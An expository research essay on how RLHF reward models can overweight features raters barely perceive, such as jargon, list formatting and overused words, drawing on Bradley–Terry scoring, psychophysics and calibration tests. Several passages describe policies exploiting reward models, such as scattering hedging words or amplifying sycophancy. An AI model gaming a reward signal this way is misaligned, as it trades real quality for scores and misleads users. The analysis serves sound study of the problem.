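# How reward models overweight features that human raters barely perceive

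## How human comparisons become a reward score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their outputs. People compare responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, and no person looks at most of what it writes during this training. Developers use comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

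The reward model stands in for the raters, the people who made the comparisons, but it can exaggerate their preferences. Raters may slightly favour responses with some feature, such as a technical word or an extra sentence, even when the difference is below what psychologists call the discrimination threshold and no rater could reliably point it out. The reward model can turn this slight preference into a consistent and much larger bonus in its scores. Training then pushes the language model, called the policy at this stage, to produce more of the feature. Judging whether the bonus is too large requires knowing what the scores mean, which the training procedure determines fairly exactly.

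### One comparison

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models, in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not Lambert's book of the same title). A user asks who the president of South Africa is. The response from Flan-T5-XXL is just the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4's response names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's response.

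The training record contains only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. GPT-4's answer was more up to date, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the record does not indicate which of these properties influenced the rater. As Lambert notes, "chosen" means only that a response was better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

Raters often report how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. Some interfaces use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others use an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Developers usually reduce these ratings to a chosen response and a rejected one. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic recorded the strength of each preference, dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences before training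 their reward model, and weighted the rest equally.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, describes the best-known version of the pipeline. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so two raters would have given opposite labels on more than a quarter of comparisons. The reward model has to represent this disagreement, and the standard way is to treat each choice as probabilistic.

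### From choices to scores

The formula for that probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that each item has a positive strength s, and that the chance of A winning against B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A chosen over B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a model that outputs arbitrary numbers, so one writes each strength as the exponential of a score, s = e^r. Dividing top and bottom by e^r(A) then gives

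P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

This is the logistic function of the score difference. Write p for the probability and solve for d. The odds p/(1 − p) come out as e^d, and so

d = log(p / (1 − p))

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the choice. A reward model's score difference is therefore a prediction about raters in disguise, and Ouyang and colleagues read it that way too. Some conversions, with natural logarithms:

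| Raters choose A | Odds | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 65.5% | 1.90 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 9.00 | 2.20 |

Score differences add up in a way that win percentages do not. A feature that adds 0.20 to a response's score raises its chance of winning from 50% to 55% if the two responses are otherwise evenly matched, but only from 90% to about 91.7% if it was already likely to win. It therefore makes sense to measure the credit a reward model gives a feature in units of score, because that amount stays the same however the two responses otherwise compare.

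Developers usually build the reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training scores the chosen and rejected responses and applies a loss of log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is now the chosen score minus the rejected one. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. Each training step widens the gap between the scores in proportion to the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so the model changes very little after a confident correct prediction and a lot after a confident wrong one.

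Suppose raters see the same contrast 100 times and choose A 55 times. Each choice of A pulls the gap up with strength 1 − p, and each choice of B pulls it down with strength p. The pulls cancel when 55(1 − p) = 45p, which gives p = 0.55 and a gap of 0.20. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a textbook with a short account of RLHF, describes the same end state, in which the model's win probabilities match the win rates in the data.

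Minimising the loss does not in itself lead to exaggeration. In this example, the average loss is 0.688 at the right gap and 0.693 at a gap of zero. A gap of 1.0, equivalent to predicting 73%, gives a loss of 0.763, so a large overshoot is worse than ignoring the contrast. If reward models overweight faint features, something other than the loss formula must be the cause.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a given response is typically compared with only one other response, once. It contrasts this with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous language models. There, the Bradley–Terry model ranks 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. With only one comparison per pair of responses, nobody can estimate how often raters would choose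 one over the other, so the reward model has to combine information from similar pairs.

Liu and colleagues write out the simplest form of this pooling. The language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers. Logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the chosen and rejected responses sets the weights. If chosen responses contain technical words a little more often than rejected ones, the fit tends to put positive weight on whatever numbers track technical words. That weight then raises the score of every later response with such words, including responses to prompts that no rater saw.

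The formula also depends on assumptions about the raters. In Sun and colleagues' interpretation, every response has one true value, and each rater adds a personal bias to it and picks the response with the higher total. The differences in bias follow a logistic distribution with the same spread for every pair. A rate of 55% then means that 55% of raters would choose A. The same formula also follows if each rater is inconsistent and would choose A 55% of the time. A dataset with only one label per pair cannot show which interpretation is correct.

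### Why only differences matter

Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the loss don't change either. Raters never have to agree on what a score of 7 means. The level of the scores is a convention, which Ouyang and colleagues set by shifting their reward model so that responses written by their contractors had an average score of zero.

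Since raters normally compare responses to the same prompt, the arbitrary constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) gives the example of a very good response to one request scoring 1 while a mediocre response to another scores 100. The paper also warns against comparing score differences across prompts. This is sensible for actual reward models, whose score differences may no longer match the log-odds, but under the Bradley–Terry model itself, a difference of 0.20 means a 55% chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response, whatever the prompt.

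Doubling every score preserves the rankings but changes the predicted probabilities. A predicted 55% chance that a rater will prefer one response over another becomes 60%, and a predicted 90% chance becomes 99%. Sun and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a reward model's purpose is to identify the better response and any transformation that keeps the order will do. This seems right when a developer generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is less convincing for the usual way of training a policy, which also uses the size of the score differences.

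In that kind of training the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly one by the name of proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity to maximise is

average score − λ × KL(policy, starting model)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it began. It is the average, over the responses the policy now writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty on the grounds that the reward model is imperfect, and an unconstrained policy may exploit its weaknesses without getting any better. Adding a constant to all scores still doesn't change which policy is best, but the size of the gaps between scores matters, because training trades extra score against extra divergence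 at a rate set by the KL weight λ. A feature with a credit of 0.60 justifies a larger move than one with a credit of 0.20, even though both credits rank the responses identically.

### What a calibrated reward model would do

A reward model is well calibrated to its raters if its score differences correctly predict how often raters choose one response over another. Among pairs with a score difference of 0.20, raters should choose the higher-scoring response 55% of the time. At a difference of 2.20, they should choose it 90% of the time. Where raters split evenly, the difference should be close to zero. Predictive accuracy does not test calibration, because doubling every score changes the predicted choice rates but not which response scores higher.

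Near-ties matter most for faint features, and common practice treats them carelessly. A reward model can learn ties directly from labels. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, includes a version of the training objective in which a tie contributes log p + log(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half and the score difference is zero. Without tie labels, the model can learn that two kinds of response are equally good only from raters who contradict one another on similar pairs. Dropping the weakest preferences, as Bai and colleagues did, removes some of those contradictions. A model could then fit the remaining data perfectly and still be too confident about the full range of pairs that raters saw.

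Bai and colleagues checked the reward model's calibration by plotting how often raters chose the response it scored higher, at each size of score difference, against the logistic curve. A reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness followed the curve very closely, and one trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident. So calibration is achievable, at least on average and on responses like those in the training data. But they also found that calibration could not be relied on once training had driven the policy towards much higher scores. And a reward model that is calibrated on average across pairs with a score difference of 0.20 could still give too much weight to technical words in some of those pairs and too little to accuracy in others.

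Newer checks measure something slightly different. *WildReward* (2026) reports a calibration error of under 3% for a reward model trained on ordinary users' conversations, but it first fitted a scale and an offset to convert score differences into confidence, and it tested against a benchmark's verdict on which response was better, not against how raters divided. *CHARM* (2025) is more relevant because it compares the win rates between language models implied by a reward model's scores with those expected from human votes in Chatbot Arena. The reward model overvalued responses from certain language models, and adjusting its scores brought the two sets of win rates closer together. This shows that scores departed from human choice rates depending on which model wrote the response, but it doesn't show which features were responsible.

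### The case of technical words

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a public preference dataset that developers have used to train many reward models. The paper treats the dataset's labels as human choices. When only one response contained jargon, it was labeled as preferred 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, it was labeled as preferred 65.5% of the time.

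A rate of 54.4% is a log-odds of about 0.18. If the responses in each pair had differed only in their use of technical words, a calibrated reward model would score the more technical response about 0.18 higher. But the responses surely differed in other ways too. An answer full of technical terms may also be more accurate or more complete, in which case part of the 0.18 comes from accuracy and completeness, and less of it from the words themselves.

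To separate the two, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to rewrite responses with more or less jargon while keeping the rest as constant as they could, then showed 100 of the resulting pairs to new raters, with three raters per pair. The majority preferred the version with more jargon in only 20.9% of pairs, whereas reward models trained on the Skywork data scored that version higher in 47.5%. The original choices suggest that a reward model should give technical words a credit of at most 0.18, assuming that the features that tend to accompany jargon make a response more appealing. The rewritten pairs suggest that the credit should be below zero. The reward models favored jargon far more often than the new raters did, but the 47.5% counts only which version scored higher, not by how much, so it cannot be converted into a credit to compare with the 0.18.

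## What raters can and cannot perceive in a comparison

The labels in the Skywork data favoured responses with technical words 54.4% of the time. That rate doesn't show whether raters noticed the technical words, or whether they would have cared if they had. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how people perceive stimuli, measures perception separately from preference. Its standard test is much like an RLHF comparison: a person sees two stimuli and says which has more of some property, such as brightness. The same test would work if raters saw two responses and said which contains more technical words. That question has a correct answer, unlike a question about preference.

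### The discrimination threshold

*Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* (May and Solomon, 2013) defines the psychometric function as the probability of a correct answer at each size of difference between two stimuli. The curve starts at 50%, since people can only guess when the stimuli are the same, and climbs towards 100%. The discrimination threshold is the difference at which the curve reaches a chosen level, commonly 75%, halfway between guessing and always being correct.

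Signal detection theory explains the shape of the curve by noise in perception. Each stimulus produces an internal impression that varies from one look to the next, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the average impressions of the two stimuli differ by Δ, the person's sensitivity to the difference is

d′ = Δ / σ

The person picks whichever stimulus gave the stronger impression. The gap between the two impressions has an average of Δ and a standard deviation of σ√2, because both impressions are noisy. The chance that the gap points the right way is therefore

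proportion correct = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A rate of 75% requires d′/√2 to be 0.674, so d′ is about 0.95. Here are some other values, next to the Bradley–Terry score difference for the same rate:

| Rate | d′ | Score difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 52.4% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 76% | 1.00 | 1.15 |

The two scales are almost proportional because they rest on similar assumptions. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) explains that normal noise on each option leads to formulas with Φ, while Gumbel noise leads to the logistic formula.

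The 75% level is only a convention. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, a study of depth perception, sets the threshold at a d′ of 1, or 76% correct. *Flexibility in choosing decision policies in gathering discrete evidence over time*, in which people told faces from cars, sets it at 82%. Perception does not change abruptly at any of these levels, and a difference below the threshold can still affect answers. With a d′ of 0.18, a person is right 55% of the time. Each answer is close to a guess, but over 400 answers, 55% is two standard errors above 50%. Anthropic's public preference dataset has 160,800 training pairs, so a reward model could learn from a difference that no rater can reliably point out.

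It may seem simpler to ask raters whether they noticed anything. The trouble is that their answers also depend on how willing they are to say yes. *Visual processing*, on perception without awareness, notes that observers who hold back when the evidence is weak get fewer answers right than observers who are ready to guess. One can correct for this by including pairs with no difference and computing

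d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the rate of saying "yes" when there is a difference, F is the rate when there is none, and z is the inverse of Φ. A cautious rater who says yes to 20% of the pairs that differ and 15% of those that don't has a d′ of 0.19. A bolder rater with rates of 60% and 53% has a d′ of 0.18. The bolder rater reports noticing the difference three times as often, yet the two are about equally sensitive to it. The correction assumes, as *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* sets out, that sensitivity stays the same when the willingness to say yes changes.

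### Luce's semiorder

In signal detection theory, even a small difference shifts the odds slightly. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) instead proposes a model of preference in which small differences have no effect. Economists had generally assumed that someone who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, must also be indifferent between x and z. Luce objected that this would require people to discriminate perfectly between levels of utility, the value they place on each option.

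*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) recounts Luce's example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. The drinker is offered 401 cups. Cup 0 contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more, so cup 400 contains five. The drinker cannot taste the difference between any cup and the next, so is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but they prefer cup 0.

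Luce's solution, the semiorder, adds a margin δ to the rule for preference. A person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

and is indifferent when neither option leads by more than δ. Suppose that the drinker's utility falls by 0.01 with each cup and that δ is 0.25 (both numbers are only for illustration). Cup 0 leads cup 20 by 0.20, and cup 20 leads cup 40 by the same amount, so the drinker is indifferent within each of these pairs. But cup 0 leads cup 40 by 0.40, and there the drinker has a preference. One can walk from cup 0 to cup 400 in 16 steps of 25 cups without ever offering the drinker a choice that matters to them.

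Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, when the number of options is finite, a person's preferences fit this rule exactly when they meet three conditions. First, no option beats itself. Second, if w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x. Third, if w beats x and x beats y, then any further option z loses to w or beats y. One can check these conditions without knowing u or δ.

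Now suppose that the drinker has to choose and flips a coin whenever indifferent. The drinker picks cup 0 over cup 1 half the time, so this comparison alone would never reveal a preference for less sugar. The drinker also flips a coin between cup 0 and cup 25, but always picks cup 0 over cup 26. A hundredth of a cube, which nobody can taste, decides the choice when the difference in sugar is already at the margin. Responses from language models differ in many ways at once, and some pairs will be close to a rater's margin for reasons unrelated to technical words. If raters value technical words slightly, adding one will push a few of those pairs past the margin. So even raters with a hard threshold can slightly favor, overall, a feature that would leave them indifferent on its own.

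It is difficult to tell from the overall choice rate whether raters get gradually better at perceiving a difference as it grows or cannot perceive it at all below a fixed margin. Benavoli and Azzimonti use separate statistical models for the limit of discernibility and random noise, both of which can make choices depart from a consistent ranking. The standard reward model includes only noise.

### Five explanations for a nearly even split

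A 52 to 48 split among raters, over many pairs of responses that might differ in some feature, has several possible explanations. The responses may not differ in that feature, or may differ by less than the detection threshold. Raters may be able to detect the difference only with effort, as with a wrong date that they would have to look up. They may notice the difference but not care, as when one response uses British spelling and the other American. Or the difference may influence their choices even though they cannot report that it did.

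Four tests help separate these explanations. Raters can judge whether the two responses differ in the feature, choose the one they prefer, explain their choice, and choose again with more time.

| Explanation | Same–different judgement | Preference over many pairs | Stated reason | With more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal responses | Chance | 50% | No consistent reason | No change |
| Below threshold | Slightly above chance at most | 50% or slightly off | Rarely the feature | Little change |
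| Costly to check | Near chance until raters check | Near 50% until raters check | The feature, once checked | Moves away from 50% |
| Noticed but unimportant | Well above chance | 50% | Something else, though raters can name the difference | No change |
| Unreported influence | Anything from near chance to perfect | Reliably off 50% | Something else | Hard to predict |

The same–different question has to name the feature, because any two responses differ in some of their wording. When it does, it distinguishes a difference that raters ignore from one that they cannot see, which a preference test alone cannot do. Extra time mainly helps raters find differences that take effort to check. A rater with ten more minutes can look up the date. Rereading two nearly identical texts helps much less, though it may average out some of the noise in perception.

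A feature below the threshold of perception can influence raters without their reporting it, but so can a feature they perceive easily. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and people cited differences in the stockings that did not exist. Anyone could see which pair was on the right, but people did not recognise that position affected their choice. Raters' failure to mention a feature is therefore weak evidence that they cannot perceive it.

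An even split can also come from firm but opposite preferences. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Raters could then split evenly, each for a reason they would stand by. Showing the same raters the same pair again distinguishes this from guessing, because only raters with firm preferences would choose consistently.

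Ghafouri and colleagues use such consistency tests to sort ratings into genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artefacts, and "non-attitudes", which are answers from people with no opinion to report. They also tested the effect of inconsistent answers in two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but opinions about harm are often unsettled, and the result doesn't show which features of a response affected raters' judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks one response in 75% of contexts may have a real, weak preference, but they think a reward model should not learn variation that depends on surface wording or the order of presentation.

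### Experiments on overused words

The most direct evidence on text features that raters barely perceive concerns chatbot vocabulary. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve" and "intricate", that ChatGPT overused and that had spread rapidly through biomedical abstracts since 2020. They asked people to choose between abstracts with and without these words. The results were inconclusive, partly because of problems with the method, but participants seemed to become wary of "delve" when it appeared in the first sentence.

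In a larger and better controlled follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue the same biomedical abstracts, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. The trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the other. They scored each word by how much its use had risen. They then generated up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and discarded any that contained notorious words such as "delve". From the rest they built 30 pairs, each with one version high in overused words and one low in them. The two versions averaged 105 and 104 words, so length could hardly have driven the choices.

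Juzek and Ward recruited 400 participants in countries of the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire raters there. After they excluded inattentive participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices favoured the version with more overused words, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.10. They had picked extreme versions to make the effect easier to detect, so the preference in ordinary comparisons is presumably even smaller.

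The evidence that this lean is real is weaker than it first appears. A chi-square test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the choices as independent, even though each participant made up to 20 of them and each pair received about 135. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and pairs. They report an average preference of 0.524 with a z-value of 33.2, but this z-value compares the preference with zero, when the relevant comparison is with one half. The z-value implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above one half, below the usual threshold for significance.

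If the preference is real, it could have several explanations, because Juzek and Ward did not ask participants whether they noticed the words. The words may have influenced participants in ways they could not report. Juzek and Ward also suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, which is harder to check directly. Giving some participants more time would test this, since the preference should shrink once they can judge the science itself. Juzek and Ward did set a minimum reading time, but kept it low enough to allow skimming.

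One result hints that noticing a word can reverse its effect. In pairs where the high-scoring version contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward think "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seemed to do earlier, but they had not planned this comparison and caution that the explanation needs more data. Still, the result is a reason to be careful about calling a feature imperceptible, since whether raters perceive it depends on how much it changes. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested rewritten responses, most raters rejected the version with more jargon, so they could evidently perceive many of the changes, though they might not notice an extra technical word or two.

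A preference rate gives a lower limit on how well people can tell two versions apart. If 52.4% of choices favour the version with more overused words, participants asked to identify that version could pick the one they preferred and be right 52.4% of the time. They might do far better if asked to look for the words, but the preference data cannot show how much better.

### What raters give as reasons

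Wu's own experiment tests how far one can trust the reasons raters give. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset. After some of the choices, a new page showed them the response they had chosen and asked them to justify it. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. In 91% of these 200 trials, raters did not object in their written justification.

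In one case, the prompt asked why Lucifer is known as the morning star, and the rater chose a response that explained the association with the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other response, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the rater praised it as specific and accurate. Other justifications matched the response the rater had originally chosen, even though the rater did not report a swap. Wu reads these as a sign of implicit memory. A third group of justifications was too vague to match either response.

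The 91% figure overstates how often raters were unaware of the swap. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater explicitly wrote that the displayed response was not the one they had chosen, so merely criticizing it did not count. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation, many of them only in a questionnaire afterwards. The raters also saw just one response on the second page, so the experiment tests whether they remembered their choice rather than whether they could perceive a difference between two texts side by side. Their preferences may also have been weak to begin with, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time.

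Some raters wrote plausible reasons for choices they had not made. When a rater says that a response won because it was accurate, the statement may sincerely describe the text on the screen but be poor evidence of what drove the choice. Varying a feature and checking whether the choices change is a better test of its influence. Stated reasons are more useful for showing what raters noticed, because a rater who mentions technical vocabulary unprompted has at least noticed it.

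### Missing thresholds

Nobody seems to have published a discrimination threshold for technical vocabulary, list formatting or length in language model responses, but such thresholds exist for charts. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) refits choices from an earlier experiment and reports 75% thresholds for judging which of two charts shows the stronger correlation. People could detect smaller differences when the correlations were already high. A threshold for technical words might likewise depend on how technical the response already is, in which case no single number would cover every prompt.

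Most measurements for text are cruder, recording how often people can tell human writing from a machine's. *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated large language models* (2023) cites a study in which people were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with GPT-3. Both models are long out of date. These rates also don't give a psychometric function, because a text by GPT-3 differs from a person's in many features and the experimenters did not vary any one of them in steps.

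Raters can also respond consistently to a feature when their accuracy is only 50%. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, describes work by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman on the cues people use to judge whether a text is human. People tended to judge a text as human when it was more grammatical and had shorter words, although the human texts were less grammatical and had slightly longer words. People were sensitive to these features but drew the wrong conclusion, which would push their accuracy down towards chance or below.

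Trained classifiers and people use different information to detect generated text. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019) found that people more easily noticed errors of meaning, while classifiers detected statistical irregularities in word choice. Those classifiers learned from labels of who wrote each text. A reward model learns from raters' choices, so training encourages it to use such an irregularity only if the irregularity correlates with those choices. That correlation can arise because the irregularity slightly influenced the raters, or because it tends to appear alongside another feature they did notice.

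## What counts as overweighting by a reward model

Suppose raters choose the more technical of two otherwise equal responses 55% of the time, and a policy trained on their choices ends up writing in jargon. Several different faults could cause this, and people tend to call all of them bias.

If raters choose the technical version 55% of the time, a reward model that has learned their preference faithfully scores it 0.20 higher, which is the log-odds of 55%, and any bias comes from the raters. The model may instead overshoot, for example by scoring the technical version 0.60 higher, which would be right only if raters chose it about 65% of the time. It may also be oversensitive, meaning it gives different scores to equally good responses. Oversensitivity depends on the quality of the responses, whatever the raters chose, so a model whose 0.20 bonus matches their choices exactly is still oversensitive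 if technical words make a response no better. Finally, the policy may exploit the bonus, whatever its source, by using far more technical words than any response the raters saw.

| Description | What to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfully learned bias | Score gap and the log-odds of raters' choices | They match, but the raters' preference is itself a bias |
| Overshoot | Score gap and the log-odds of raters' choices | The score gap is too large |
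| Oversensitivity | Scores of equally good responses | They differ |
| Exploitation | The policy's responses before and after training | More of the feature, with no gain in quality |

A policy can exploit a reward model even when the model gives a feature no more weight than its training labels do. In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a preference dataset in which 80% of the pairs contained one correct and one incorrect response. In the other 20%, both responses were equally correct, and the label favoured the one with hedging words such as "possibly". A reward model trained on these labels should give hedging some credit, because the labels do. A policy trained on its scores first answered a riddle sensibly enough, then began to scatter "possibly" through the answer.

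### Why counting wins is misleading

A common test for bias uses matched pairs, two versions of a response that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. Researchers count how often raters prefer the version with more of the feature and how often the reward model scores it higher, then compare the two percentages. These percentages don't measure the size of the score gap. For example, *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) records a reward model's preference as −1 if the first response scores lower and as 1 otherwise, so the result is 1 whether the first response leads by 0.01, leads by 10, or ties.

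A perfectly calibrated reward model can do very badly on this test. If raters choose the featured version 55% of the time in every pair, the model should add 0.20 to that version's score in every pair. It then ranks the featured version first in 100% of pairs, 45 points above the human rate, without making any error. The gap arises because the raters' percentage includes the randomness of individual choices, while the model's score is an estimate that averages it out.

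The human percentage also depends on how many raters see each pair, if researchers count majorities. Suppose again that every rater has a 55% chance of choosing the featured version, independently of the others:

| Raters per pair | Pairs in which the majority prefers the featured version |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 401 | 98% |

Each person's preferences are the same in all of these rows. An experimenter would find a large discrepancy between people and the reward model with three raters per pair, but almost none with 401.

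Counting wins can hide overshoot too. A reward model with a credit of 2.0, ten times too large, also ranks the featured version first in every pair. Real matched pairs are never perfectly matched, so their scores differ for other reasons as well. If those differences follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5, a credit of 1.0, five times too large, puts the featured version first in only 58% of pairs, which is close to the human rate of 55%.

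The counts can show that a reward model rewards a feature raters dislike. In the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, raters usually rejected the version with more jargon. With only three raters per pair, some of those majorities may be accidental. But if raters disliked jargon in most of these pairs, a calibrated model would have ranked that version lower in most of them, and the reward models did so in only about half.

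### Comparing sizes

Testing for overshoot requires comparing the score gap in matched pairs with the log-odds of raters' choices. Converting the overall choice rate to log-odds and comparing it with the average score gap can give a false result when raters' preference for the featured version varies between pairs. Suppose that raters choose the featured version 90% of the time in half the pairs and 20% of the time in the rest. The overall rate is 55%, or 0.20 in log-odds. A calibrated model's gaps are 2.20 and −1.39, which average 0.41, so the comparison would wrongly indicate an overshoot by a factor of two.

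Raters can even favor a feature that the reward model scores lower on average. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that raters can prefer responses that agree with the user at any rate below 100%, while a reward model that fits their choices exactly gives agreeing responses a lower average score than disagreeing ones. This can happen when a few agreeing responses score very low. For example, if every disagreeing response scores 0, 95% of agreeing ones score 2, and the other 5% score −60, agreeing responses win about 84% of comparisons, but their average score is −1.1.

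A safer method is to convert each score gap into a predicted choice rate before averaging, then compare the average with the raters' overall rate. In the example with 90% and 20%, the predictions average 55%, as they should. This works even with one rater per pair, if there are enough pairs.

If a reward model doubles every score difference, it gives every feature too much weight, including accuracy. This is fairly harmless in training with a KL penalty, because doubling all scores has the same effect on the best policy as halving the KL weight λ, so a developer can undo it by doubling λ. But no value of λ can correct a reward model that exaggerates the value of technical words more than the value of accuracy. So it makes sense to rescale the scores to fit raters' choices overall before checking whether one feature still gets too much weight.

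### Discriminative ability and specificity

Oversensitivity needs a different measure, since it concerns pairs with no better response. Viswanathan and colleagues suppose that each response to a prompt has a true utility u, which is a whole number, so that responses fall into classes of equal quality. They then define two properties of a reward model r:

discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b), given u(a) > u(b))

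specificity = P(r(a) = r(b), given u(a) = u(b))

Oversensitivity is one minus specificity. Two different texts rarely get exactly the same score on a continuous scale, so the definitions include a tolerance ε. One response counts as ahead only if its score is higher by more than ε. Otherwise, the two count as tied.

Most benchmarks contain only pairs in which one response is better, so they measure only discriminative ability. If they also included equally good pairs, a reward model's accuracy would be an average of its discriminative ability and specificity, weighted by the shares of unequal and equal pairs.

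A reward model can rank perfectly and still have poor specificity. Viswanathan and colleagues write the score as

r = s × u + d + η

where s is the distance between neighbouring classes, d is a constant and η is a deviation unrelated to quality, such as a credit for style. They assume that η always lies between −s/2 and s/2. Take s = 1 and d = 0, with bad responses at u = 0 and good ones at u = 1. Bad responses score between −0.5 and 0.5, and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good response beats every bad one, so discriminative ability is perfect. But two good responses can differ by almost 1, which is as much as the average good response differs from the average bad one. They almost never score exactly the same.

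A larger tolerance turns some of those differences into ties, at the cost of also ignoring some real differences. If η is equally likely to take any value in its range, the difference between two such deviations has a triangular distribution, and the areas of its tails give, for neighbouring classes and with ε in units of s,

discriminative ability = 1 − ε²/2

specificity = 1 − (1 − ε)²

average of the two = 1/2 + ε − (3/4)ε²

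The average of discriminative ability and specificity is highest at a tolerance of ε = 2/3, where its slope, 1 − (3/2)ε, is zero. At that tolerance, discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and their average is 5/6. A score with only two values and a cut-off at 0.5 would get an average of 1, because no deviation in this model is large enough to cross the cut-off.

The bound of 5/6 is specific to uniform noise. Normally distributed deviations sometimes cross the cut-off, so a two-valued score also makes mistakes. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that it still has a higher average than the continuous score, though the difference vanishes as the noise shrinks. When the distance between classes is four standard deviations, for example, their formulas give the two-valued score an average of 0.955, while the continuous score reaches 0.89 at its best tolerance. These results show that a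 reward model can be oversensitive and still have excellent benchmark accuracy. They assume that classes of equal quality exist and, for the two-valued score, that somebody knows the cut-off. The paper's clustering algorithm is meant to estimate such classes in practice.

### Correct answers with unequal scores

One of the paper's examples is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. If this 18-point gap were log-odds, raters would choose Djokovic about 66 million times for each time they chose Farah. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, yet their scores differ by 6.5. With a tolerance of 3, Viswanathan and colleagues put the model's discriminative ability on this prompt at 83.3%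 and its specificity at 25%. The ranking was also imperfect, since Farah scored below Jack Sock, one of the two incorrect answers.

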